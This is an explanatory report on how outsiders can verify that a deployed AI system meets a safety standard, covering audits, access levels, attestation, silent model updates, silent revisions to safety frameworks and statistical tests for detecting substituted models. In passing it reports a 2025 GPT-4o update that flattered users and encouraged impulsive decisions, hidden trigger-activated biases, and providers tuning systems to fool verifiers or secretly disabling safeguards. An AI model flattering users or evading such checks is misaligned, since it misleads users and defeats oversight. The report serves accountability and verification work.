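# How users and third parties can check whether a deployed AI system meets a safety standard

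## What a user would need to know, and who holds the information

Checking whether a deployed AI system meets a safety standard means gathering evidence that the system people use has the properties its maker claims. This is harder than auditing company accounts or inspecting aircraft because the maker can change the system at any time, and because the system usually runs on the maker's computers, so customers see only their inputs and its outputs. The *provider* is the company that runs the system and makes the safety claim. A *verifier* is anyone who checks the claim without running the system, such as a customer, researcher, auditor or regulator. The customer wants *user-side assurance*, which is justified confidence that the system they are using meets the stated standard.

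Suppose a clinic buys access to a chatbot that answers staff questions about medicines. The provider claims that the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one in 10,000 dosage questions, and that an independent auditor tested it on 1 October. In December the clinic's pharmacist has to decide whether staff may rely on it. The clinic's own experience would take too long to settle this, because staff who ask 40 dosage questions each working day need about a year to ask 10,000. In that time, a chatbot exactly at the claimed limit would give one dangerous answer on average, and a chatbot ten times worse would give about ten. Somebody would also have to recognise those answers as dangerous.

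*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, opens with questions that people outside a company might ask. The first is whether a user with sensitive documents to translate could verify a developer's privacy promises. The paper counts a claim as verifiable if it is precise enough to be proven false and if evidence and argument can make it more or less likely, even without certainty. It also notes that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, although people mostly care about the general ones. For example, a rate of dosage errors could in principle be tested, but "safe" is too general to test as it stands.

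Four years later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, addressed the subject in a report on AI accountability. One chapter, *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its maker claims from judging the system by criteria independent of those claims. Checking a claim lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and US consumer protection law already offers remedies against false claims. However, a provider can pass such a check by claiming very little.

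### The links of a safety claim

The statement the clinic is relying on is true only if five separate claims are all true, and different parties hold the evidence for them.

| Link | What has to be true | Information needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Dangerous", "relevant" and the rate have fixed meanings | Written definitions and scoring rules | Whoever wrote the standard, here the provider and the auditor |
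| Measurement | The test measured that criterion | The questions, the answers, the grading, the settings of the system under test | The auditor, and the provider who arranged the access |
| Report | The published result matches what the test found | Complete results, abandoned runs, contract terms on publication | The auditor and the provider |
| Identity | The system tested on 1 October is the one answering now | Everything that shaped answers on both dates | The provider alone |
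| Fit | The clinic's use resembles the test | The test questions, and the clinic's real questions and patients | The auditor has one half, the clinic the other |

Applying the criterion requires some difficult judgments. Suppose a nurse asks for a dose without giving the patient's age, and the chatbot gives one that is right for an adult but would harm a small child. Two careful graders could score that answer differently, and when the limit is one failure in 10,000, a handful of such disagreements can decide whether the chatbot passes.

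The auditor then needs to ask far more questions than most people would expect. If the true error rate is *p* and the auditor draws questions independently from the relevant kind, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 or worse with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 30,000 questions with no dangerous answer, enough to bring that chance below 5% when *p* is 1/10,000. With only 1,000 such questions, the auditor can rule out only rates worse than about one in 330. So the pharmacist needs to know how many questions the auditor asked as well as the result.

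*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. Even an honest auditor may have signed a contract that lets the provider choose which results to publish.

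Identity is the link the clinic has the least control over. The *served configuration* is everything that shapes an answer at the moment of use: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the provider's standing instructions to it, filters, tools, the routing of requests and the serving software. A provider can change any of these without telling customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A *bound claim* lets a later party establish that the system in use is the one somebody tested. The clinic's claim, as worded, is bound only to a date.

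Whether the chatbot fits the clinic depends on how the clinic uses it, which only the clinic knows. The clinic might treat mostly children, paste in laboratory results, or ask its questions in Portuguese. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) puts a system's suitability for its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context" near the top of its list for auditors. To check whether the test reflects the clinic's use, someone has to see both the test questions and the clinic's questions. But the auditor has reason to keep the test questions secret, so that the provider cannot tune the chatbot to them, and the clinic has patient records to protect.

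The whole claim holds only if all five links do. If the pharmacist were 90% sure of each link, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the whole claim would be about 59%. That confidence can never exceed confidence in the least certain link, so a provider that spends heavily on a larger test does little to raise it if customers still have to guess which model they are using.

### Four kinds of requirement

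The word "standard" covers requirements of quite different kinds, and what the clinic can check depends on which kind the provider has in mind.

Some standards govern a management process, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the main example in AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. It sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system within an organisation (IEC, 2023). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certifier, had certified it under the standard (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement lists policies, testing and monitoring, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities, which are company practices rather than measurements of how Claude behaves.

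Such a certificate tells the clinic little about one product, because a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing models before release and that staff follow it without judging whether the pass mark was strict. Two certified providers could run the same procedure, one with a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 and the other with a limit of one in 100. Management certification is still expected to benefit products. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, describes an organisation certified to the general quality management standard as one that consistently provides products meeting customers' requirements. But their *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, warns that certifying the system does not certify the products or mean that the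 company will never have to recall any. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the AI management standard, which concerns organisational practice, from the EU's AI Act, which targets individual systems. The certificate is still useful to the pharmacist because a company with working change control is more likely to retest after an update.

A measured threshold is a number and a way of measuring it. The best-known example is from civil aviation, where guidance for certifying large aircraft allows a potentially catastrophic failure only if its average probability is around one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. The clinic's one in 10,000 has the same form. AI companies' published safety policies seldom set thresholds this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies'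 policies, and every one scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

Those policies are themselves a type of standard, the company safety framework, in which a developer describes how it will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The field's immaturity explains only part of this, since a company that adopted the best existing practices of its peers would have scored 54%. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, and an outsider can hardly show that a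 company failed to consider something. The grades cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

Stelling and colleagues also describe a checkable framework, in which the company states the greatest probability and severity of harm it accepts and sets thresholds for two measurable indicators, one of risk and one of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the company must pause unless the safeguards meet theirs. Even this would not help the clinic much. Frameworks concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a provider could comply fully with one even if its chatbot doubled a child's dose of morphine.

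Last, a provider may make an *absence claim*, which is a claim that the system lacks some property, such as a dangerous capability or a hidden objective. Developers rely on such claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list the "inability argument", that a model cannot do the dangerous thing, among the usual forms. One counterexample refutes an absence claim, but testers may fail to find one only because they didn't search well enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call the missed cases false negatives, and point out that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do. Suppose the clinic's provider also promised that the chatbot has no hidden tendency to favour one manufacturer's drugs.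 Thirty thousand ordinary questions could support the dosage figure, which is about ordinary questions, but still miss a bias that appears only after a phrase no tester thought to type.

### Who can see what

Verifiers differ most in what they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI systems after an incident, describes which materials each party can examine. The model's owner typically has *white-box* access, to the weights, the training data and the training process. A business that deploys someone else's model has *grey-box* access, to logs, the prompts in force and records of the tools the system used. An outside regulator who arrives after the incident has *black-box* access, to inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and depends on the model's holder for anything more. The clinic bought a finished product, so it has the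 same access as the regulator, plus its own record of questions and answers if it kept one.

Definitions of grey-box access vary. Charnock and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which a deploying business's logs may not contain. Sources agree that black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens the full weights and internal computations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data, though the forensic guide includes it.

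Evaluators also need more than access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data and the company's internal test results. Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from model access, and note that the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three access levels, which are black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3).

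How much access auditors need is disputed, though the main positions are partly compatible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any model design and is easy to repeat. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough, because auditors who also have the weights can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Deeper access strengthens the measurement link, but it may not help the clinic establish identity, meaning that the system it uses is the one that was audited. A black-box test covers only the system behind the interface at the time, and an auditor who studied the weights in the provider's office in October does not thereby know which model is answering in December.

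The clinic has the least reason to believe the people with the best access to information. Brundage and colleagues note that companies speak with inside knowledge but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have neither. Publishing everything would create other problems. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can let outsiders work out a model's size and design, and details of safeguards can help people defeat them. NTIA also records an objection from BSA, a software industry group, that compulsory disclosure of internal assessments would make companies examine themselves less thoroughly. These problems explain the interest in auditors who see confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

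### Two meanings of "attestation"

Accountants and computer engineers both use the word *attestation* for cases where someone who holds information vouches for it to someone who does not, but they mean different things by it. In accounting, a company's management asserts that the company complies with a standard, and an independent firm examines the assertion and gives an opinion. The accounting firm PwC recommended this arrangement for AI in its comments to NTIA. *Self-attestation* omits the independent firm, leaving only the provider's own statement of compliance, backed by evidence the provider chose.

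When engineers talk about attestation, they mean a statement signed by a machine. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains that remote attestation uses a "root of trust", such as a secret key in isolated memory, to sign a measurement of a system. A distant party can then check, for example, which version of a program is running. In *hardware attestation*, a chip signs a report of the software and data loaded into a protected environment.

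An auditor's opinion and a chip's signature support different parts of the clinic's claim. An auditor can give an opinion on nearly anything, including whether the test questions were sensible, but the opinion is only as reliable as the auditor is competent and independent. A chip's signature covers only what the chip measured. It could help show that the model file loaded in December matches the one the auditor tested in October, but it would be valid even if that model gave lethal advice. A pharmacist who reads that a chatbot's safety is "attested" therefore has to find out who or what signed the attestation and what it covers. The 2020 report already described a commercial use of chip signatures, which was to assure cloud customers that a provider is not saving money by running a weaker model than the one it advertised.

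## Tying a safety result to the system being served

The auditor's report of 1 October and the chatbot the clinic uses carry the same product name. With ordinary software, a name and version number usually identify the program that was tested, because publishers keep released versions fixed. A customer who has doubts can compute a *hash* of the program file, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if they change. The clinic has no file to check because the provider produces each answer on its own computers. Several components contribute to that answer, and the product name only determines where the clinic's question is sent.

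### What can change under one name

The table lists the main components of a served configuration, with a change to each that would leave the chatbot's name as it was.

| Component | What it does | A change the name would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Further training, or storing the numbers less precisely to save money (*quantization*) |
| System prompt | Gives the provider's standing instructions | Deleting an instruction to ask for the patient's age |
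| Retrieval and tools | Look up documents, do calculations | Switching to a different drug reference |
| Safety filters | Block or redirect some questions and answers | Loosening a filter on overdose questions |
| Routing | Chooses which model answers | Sending short questions to a cheaper model |
| Answer settings | Control randomness and how long the model works | Cutting the time allowed for reasoning |
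| Serving software and hardware | Run the calculation | Moving to chips that round numbers differently |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into changes to the model, to the system around it, and to the surface through which people use it. Surface changes include differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface that customers' own software uses. A *silent update* is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. If a provider announces a new filter with that information, the update is not silent, but the October test may be just as out of date.

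Filters and routing can determine which model answers a user's request. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, is for a small group of approved users. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, and said at launch that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But it had set the filters to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, so a clinic asking about medicines might get Opus 4.8 far more often than the average customer. Anthropic also said it would keep refining the filters. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026), which reports the two models' test results, the company added a note that the earlier text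 had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

Buying the same model from a different company can also change the system. *Inference hosts* are companies that run models for customers, including models that others developed. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. The hosts Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI states the numerical precision it uses. If the auditor tested the clinic's chatbot through the provider's own API but the clinic bought it through a host, they could have been using different systems even on the same day.

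### When a claim is bound

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a precise account of what the clinic is missing. They start with *resolution*, the step from a name to a system. Let *I* be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of configurations that matter to the claim. A resolution is a mapping

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥},

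where ⊥ means that the identifier leads to nothing. The result can depend on the circumstances, so *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that identifier *i* reaches in circumstances *c*, for example on a particular day, in a particular country, from a particular account.

*Referential stability* means that the name keeps leading to the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis write stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in a context *C*. A safety claim about the system called *i*, for use in context *C*, is *bound* if

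stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

The second condition rules out names that can't be used to reach a system, such as the name of a retired model. A claim that fails either condition is unbound. It may still be true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can use the name to reach that system.

For the clinic, *i* is the chatbot's product name, and the main difficulty is choosing *C*. *C* has to include the auditor's session on 1 October and every session in which the clinic's staff rely on the answers. If it covered only December, the name could be completely stable and still refer to a system the auditor never tested. Auditors often test a model before release through a separate interface, in which case *C* has to include that interface too. Stability can also fail within a single day if the provider is trying a new version on some customers or applies different filters in different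 countries.

A provider can change a system without acting in bad faith. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the ordinary case and consider deliberate concealment separately. In deliberate concealment, a provider tunes the changed system to answer a verifier's expected questions as the old one did.

The definition is hard to apply because providers change something almost constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore call a resolution unstable only when one name leads to *materially* different configurations. Switching to a chip that rounds numbers differently might alter a few dosage answers or none, and nobody can be sure which without asking the questions again. Checking for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions each time.

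Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider log any change to a component such as a filter or system prompt, update its documentation when the system's answers to a fixed set of prompts change by more than a threshold amount, and repeat the full safety evaluation when its abilities or refusals shift substantially. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to the fixed prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changes.

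The clinic's product name works like a branch name in Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, where a branch name moves to each new version. A Git tag marks one version and is meant to stay there, although someone can move it. Many AI providers also sell *snapshots*, fixed versions with their own identifiers, which are like tags because users rely on the provider not to change them. A Git commit hash can't be moved to a different version, because Git computes it from the content.

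### A version stamp on each answer

With each answer, one of OpenAI's APIs could return a short code called `system_fingerprint`, which was more detailed than a snapshot name. Developers were supposed to watch this code for signs that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from two general model names and four dated snapshots. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100, with the same settings, from one account and one internet address, so that any variation would come from OpenAI's side.

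| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes in two months. A customer who recorded the code during a test and later saw a different one would have learned almost nothing about whether the test result still applied.

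OpenAI's API reference describes the code as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with", but OpenAI does not publish what goes into it. Some codes may differ only because the requests went to different groups of machines, so the 223 codes for gpt-4.1 do not mean that OpenAI ran 223 different models under that name. The overlaps between names suggest that the code did carry some information about the model. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the name pointed to that snapshot at the time, and no two dated snapshots shared a code. The study shows that the code is not a stable reference, but it does not show that the models' safety behaviour changed, because Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not grade answers.

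OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and the example answers from its newer GPT-6 Astra model omit it. Documenting how the code is generated would have solved only part of the problem. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a field with the same name and publicly documents how its code is generated. By default, the code combines the software version, the way the work is split across chips, and part of a hash covering the model's identity and quantization. But whoever runs the server can replace the code with any text or switch it off.

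### From the safety report to the answer

Abraham and Bucknall looked at the wider *chain of custody*, the checkable links from a published evaluation to the system that answers the user. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers seven inference hosts and nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One rater used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each of the nine companies and four separate questions about the hosts, and recorded the evidence for every score. Where a company's documents had changed, the rater used archived copies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so a second rater might have decided some borderline cases differently. A zero means the rater found no public evidence of a practice, though the company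 may still follow it privately.

Companies scored much better on publishing safety results than on tying them to a product. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, and all nine offer model names with a version or date. Only Anthropic names the tested snapshot in its safety report, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. For Claude Opus 4.7, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious when the concern is what a model might be able to do, but some of the scores are then not those of the product on sale. None of the nine companies lets an outsider link an answer from the API to the evaluation that is supposed to cover it. None of the seven that run a consumer chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it uses.

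OpenAI had the highest total, 23 points out of 37, but readers of its GPT-5 safety report still can't confirm that the tested system is the one being served. The forty-page report gives scores for many kinds of harmful request and calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers see other names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. OpenAI could fix that by adding one line, but customers would still need some way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters now used under that name are the ones in the report. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't help because it applies to the whole service rather than to a version, and its terms of use restrict some of the outside testing that might help customers check.

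The API of the Chinese company DeepSeek has accepted the model name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the model behind that name went through ten releases, which DeepSeek documented in published release notes. A reader can therefore work out which release was tested from the date of the test, but not from the name alone.

The host Replicate does better because it identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash and later request exactly the same version. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other hosts lack this link between test and system because of what companies choose to expose, rather than because of a technical barrier. That seems right for the model file, since a hash can identify the weights without revealing them. It is less clear for a large chatbot service, where staff may need to change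 a filter within the hour to stop an attack. Each change would produce a new hash and raise the question of whether the old test still holds. A customer who receives only answers also has to trust Replicate to run the version requested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a model changing while its name stayed the same is the "sycophancy" episode of April 2025, when GPT-4o in ChatGPT began agreeing with people too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an updated model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

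Within about five days, someone using GPT-4o could therefore have been served the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again, all under the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had given too little information. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the launch in May 2024. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

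A bound claim would have shown those researchers that the system had changed, but not that the new version was worse. OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The clinic's chatbot could likewise give the right dose when asked plainly but agree when a tired nurse wrongly writes "it's 50 milligrams, isn't it?" An auditor who asked it 30,000 neutral questions about doses would miss this.

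After something goes wrong, regulators can have trouble identifying which version of an AI system was responsible. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix. A regulator who cannot tell the two versions apart has difficulty establishing whether the fix worked.

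### When the standard changes instead

A safety claim can also go out of date when the provider rewrites the standard, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the provider of the clinic's chatbot raises its published limit from one dangerous answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The provider can still truthfully say that the chatbot meets its standard, but a pharmacist who reads only the current page will not know that the standard now allows ten times as many dangerous answers.

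In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often AI developers' accounts of revisions to their safety frameworks leave out material changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, how firmly it binds the company or what follows from a bad result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change.

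Companies had published accounts of the changes for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. On a strict reading, 64% of these changes were silent, meaning the company did not report in its account that the commitment, or a recognisable group containing it, had moved in that direction. On a lenient reading, which accepts any mention of the right group of commitments, 30% were silent. The figures differ because some descriptions were vague. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger level partly by AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of the changes. In one of these revisions, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test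 with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Excluding new commitments, Zhu found that 75% of material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict reading, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies usually mentioned the general subject of a weakened commitment, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear than when they strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

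These percentages are approximate. Claude models first classified the changes, including those to Anthropic's own framework, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No second person classified the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty changes, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or partly announced, but the overall rates moved by only a few points. Grouping the changes by section of the document lowers the strict figure from 64% to 49%.

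A document's version number does not always identify its exact text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But between February and late March 2025, Meta changed the scope stated at the start of version 1.1 of its framework, so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. Two people could therefore have cited version 1.1 and disagreed about which models it covered.

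Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all the edits would meet this requirement, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, in February 2026, when 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of these silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

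The clinic can easily protect itself from this kind of change. The pharmacist can save the standard on the day the clinic signs the contract and compare it with the current text whenever the provider repeats its claim. The clinic cannot check the chatbot for changes in this way, because it cannot save a copy of it.

### What providers offer now

The strongest promise so far about the model itself is in *Model IDs and versioning*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, each model identifier refers to a single snapshot, and Anthropic promises not to change its weights or configuration. An updated model gets a new identifier. If the clinic's provider built its chatbot on such a model and named the identifier in the October report, the pharmacist could at least rule out retraining as a reason for different answers, as long as Anthropic keeps its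 promise.

The promise does not cover all of the served configuration. Anthropic states on the same page that the request router, safety filters and sampling logic (the software that picks each next word) can change under an existing identifier, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Whether a difference is minor depends on the use. A small change to a filter might go unnoticed by nearly all of Anthropic's customers and still let through an answer about a lethal dose that the October version would have blocked. The chatbot's provider can also change the system prompt or the drug reference without changing the model.

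Anthropic also doesn't offer customers a way to check that it is keeping the promise. The identifier in an API response is the company's own statement about what it ran. OpenAI is phasing out its fingerprint without describing a replacement in the API reference. The gap that Abraham and Bucknall reported in August therefore remains at both companies.

Ristea and Mavroudis see two ways to tie a safety result to the system being served. One is hardware attestation, which needs special chips and the provider's cooperation. The other is for outsiders to send the same questions at intervals and test statistically whether the answers still look as if they come from the same model, which doesn't require the provider's permission.

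## Detecting a substituted or altered model from its answers

A language model chooses each *token* (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so if the pharmacist asks the clinic's chatbot the same dosage question twice, the wording will usually differ even though nothing has changed. Answers can still differ with the randomness set to zero. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts at that setting to commercial hosts and to their own copies of the same two models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because hosts use different chips and serving software. An outsider therefore has to collect many answers and judge whether, taken together, they could plausibly have come from the named model.

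### Comparing two samples of answers

Suppose the clinic's provider says that its chatbot is simply Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, with no added instructions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat checking such a claim as a comparison of two probability distributions. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the named model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the service does. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the two are equal,

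*H*₀: *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the test,

and abandons it only if the answers would be very surprising under it.

The auditor needs a set of prompts, a sample of the service's answers and a trusted *reference*, usually a copy of the model running on the auditor's own computers with the same settings. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from both the service and the reference, or 250 from each.

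To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count *k*. If the service runs the named model, its answers should resemble the reference answers about as closely as the reference answers resemble one another. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures any shortfall:

MMD² = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)].

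Here *p* and *p*′ are separate answers from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are separate answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. When the two distributions are equal, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Even if the service runs the named model, the discrepancy computed from a few hundred answers will not be exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce. A *permutation test* estimates this. The auditor mixes all 500 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 250, computes the discrepancy between the groups, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the service runs the named model, the true split into service and reference answers is another random split. Suppose only 12 of the 1,000 random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the true one. The *p-value* is then 0.012, and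 an auditor who had set the limit at 0.05 concludes that the service differs from the reference. With that limit, about one in twenty services that run the named model will fail by chance.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because the test may miss a real difference. The chance that it detects a real difference is called its *power*. With 250 answers from each side, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five open models. These included quantized copies and copies with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test caught every swap between different models except within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version, which is nearly nine times larger, only 75% of the time.

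The test detects changes in wording, whether or not they matter medically. A harmless change in how the chatbot opens its answers could make the chatbot fail. But if an update raised its rate of dangerous answers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of 250 answers would probably contain no dangerous ones before or after the update. The auditor's copy also has to match the full configuration that the provider runs. If the provider adds a system prompt that the auditor doesn't have, the chatbot can fail even if its model hasn't been substituted or altered.

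### What each method can catch

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot which model it is. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family or developer, but gave reliable details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt often made a model give another company's name.

An auditor can also try to identify a model by its style. The auditor collects thousands of answers from each candidate model and trains a smaller model, called a text classifier, to recognise which one wrote them. Earlier researchers had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart, and around 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, to separate the originals from quantized copies. Accuracy stayed near 50%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary benchmarks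 did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit quantized copy scored 77.8%.

Published results conflict on how well equality testing detects quantized copies. Gao and colleagues found it strong against both 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Cai and colleagues, using the same kind of prompts and the same answer length, found that its power against quantized copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was often close to the false alarm rate of 5%. The test's power on one set of models therefore doesn't reliably predict its power on another.

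A provider could also notice equality testing, because few real users ask the same thing ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor also draws 100 answers from the reference copy. The auditor then scores every answer by how far down the reference copy's list of likely next tokens each token came. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.37. When both sides run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together more than chance would explain, the auditor concludes that the service is running something else.

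Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of each test as the share of substituted answers rose from none to all. A perfect detector would score close to 1, and one that ignored the answers would score 0.05. The uniformity test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three models, and equality testing scored between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither scored above 0.16 on any 8-bit copy. Both did much better when the service had secretly added instructions meant to switch off the model's safeguards, with the uniformity test scoring at least 0.86. This is encouraging for safety claims, since such instructions matter more than slight rounding of the model's weights.

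The uniformity test also avoided a false alarm raised by equality testing, which flagged a copy of Mistral 7B hosted on Hugging Face in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place and ruined the position-by-position comparison. Once they restored the space, equality testing flagged the service only 21% of the time.

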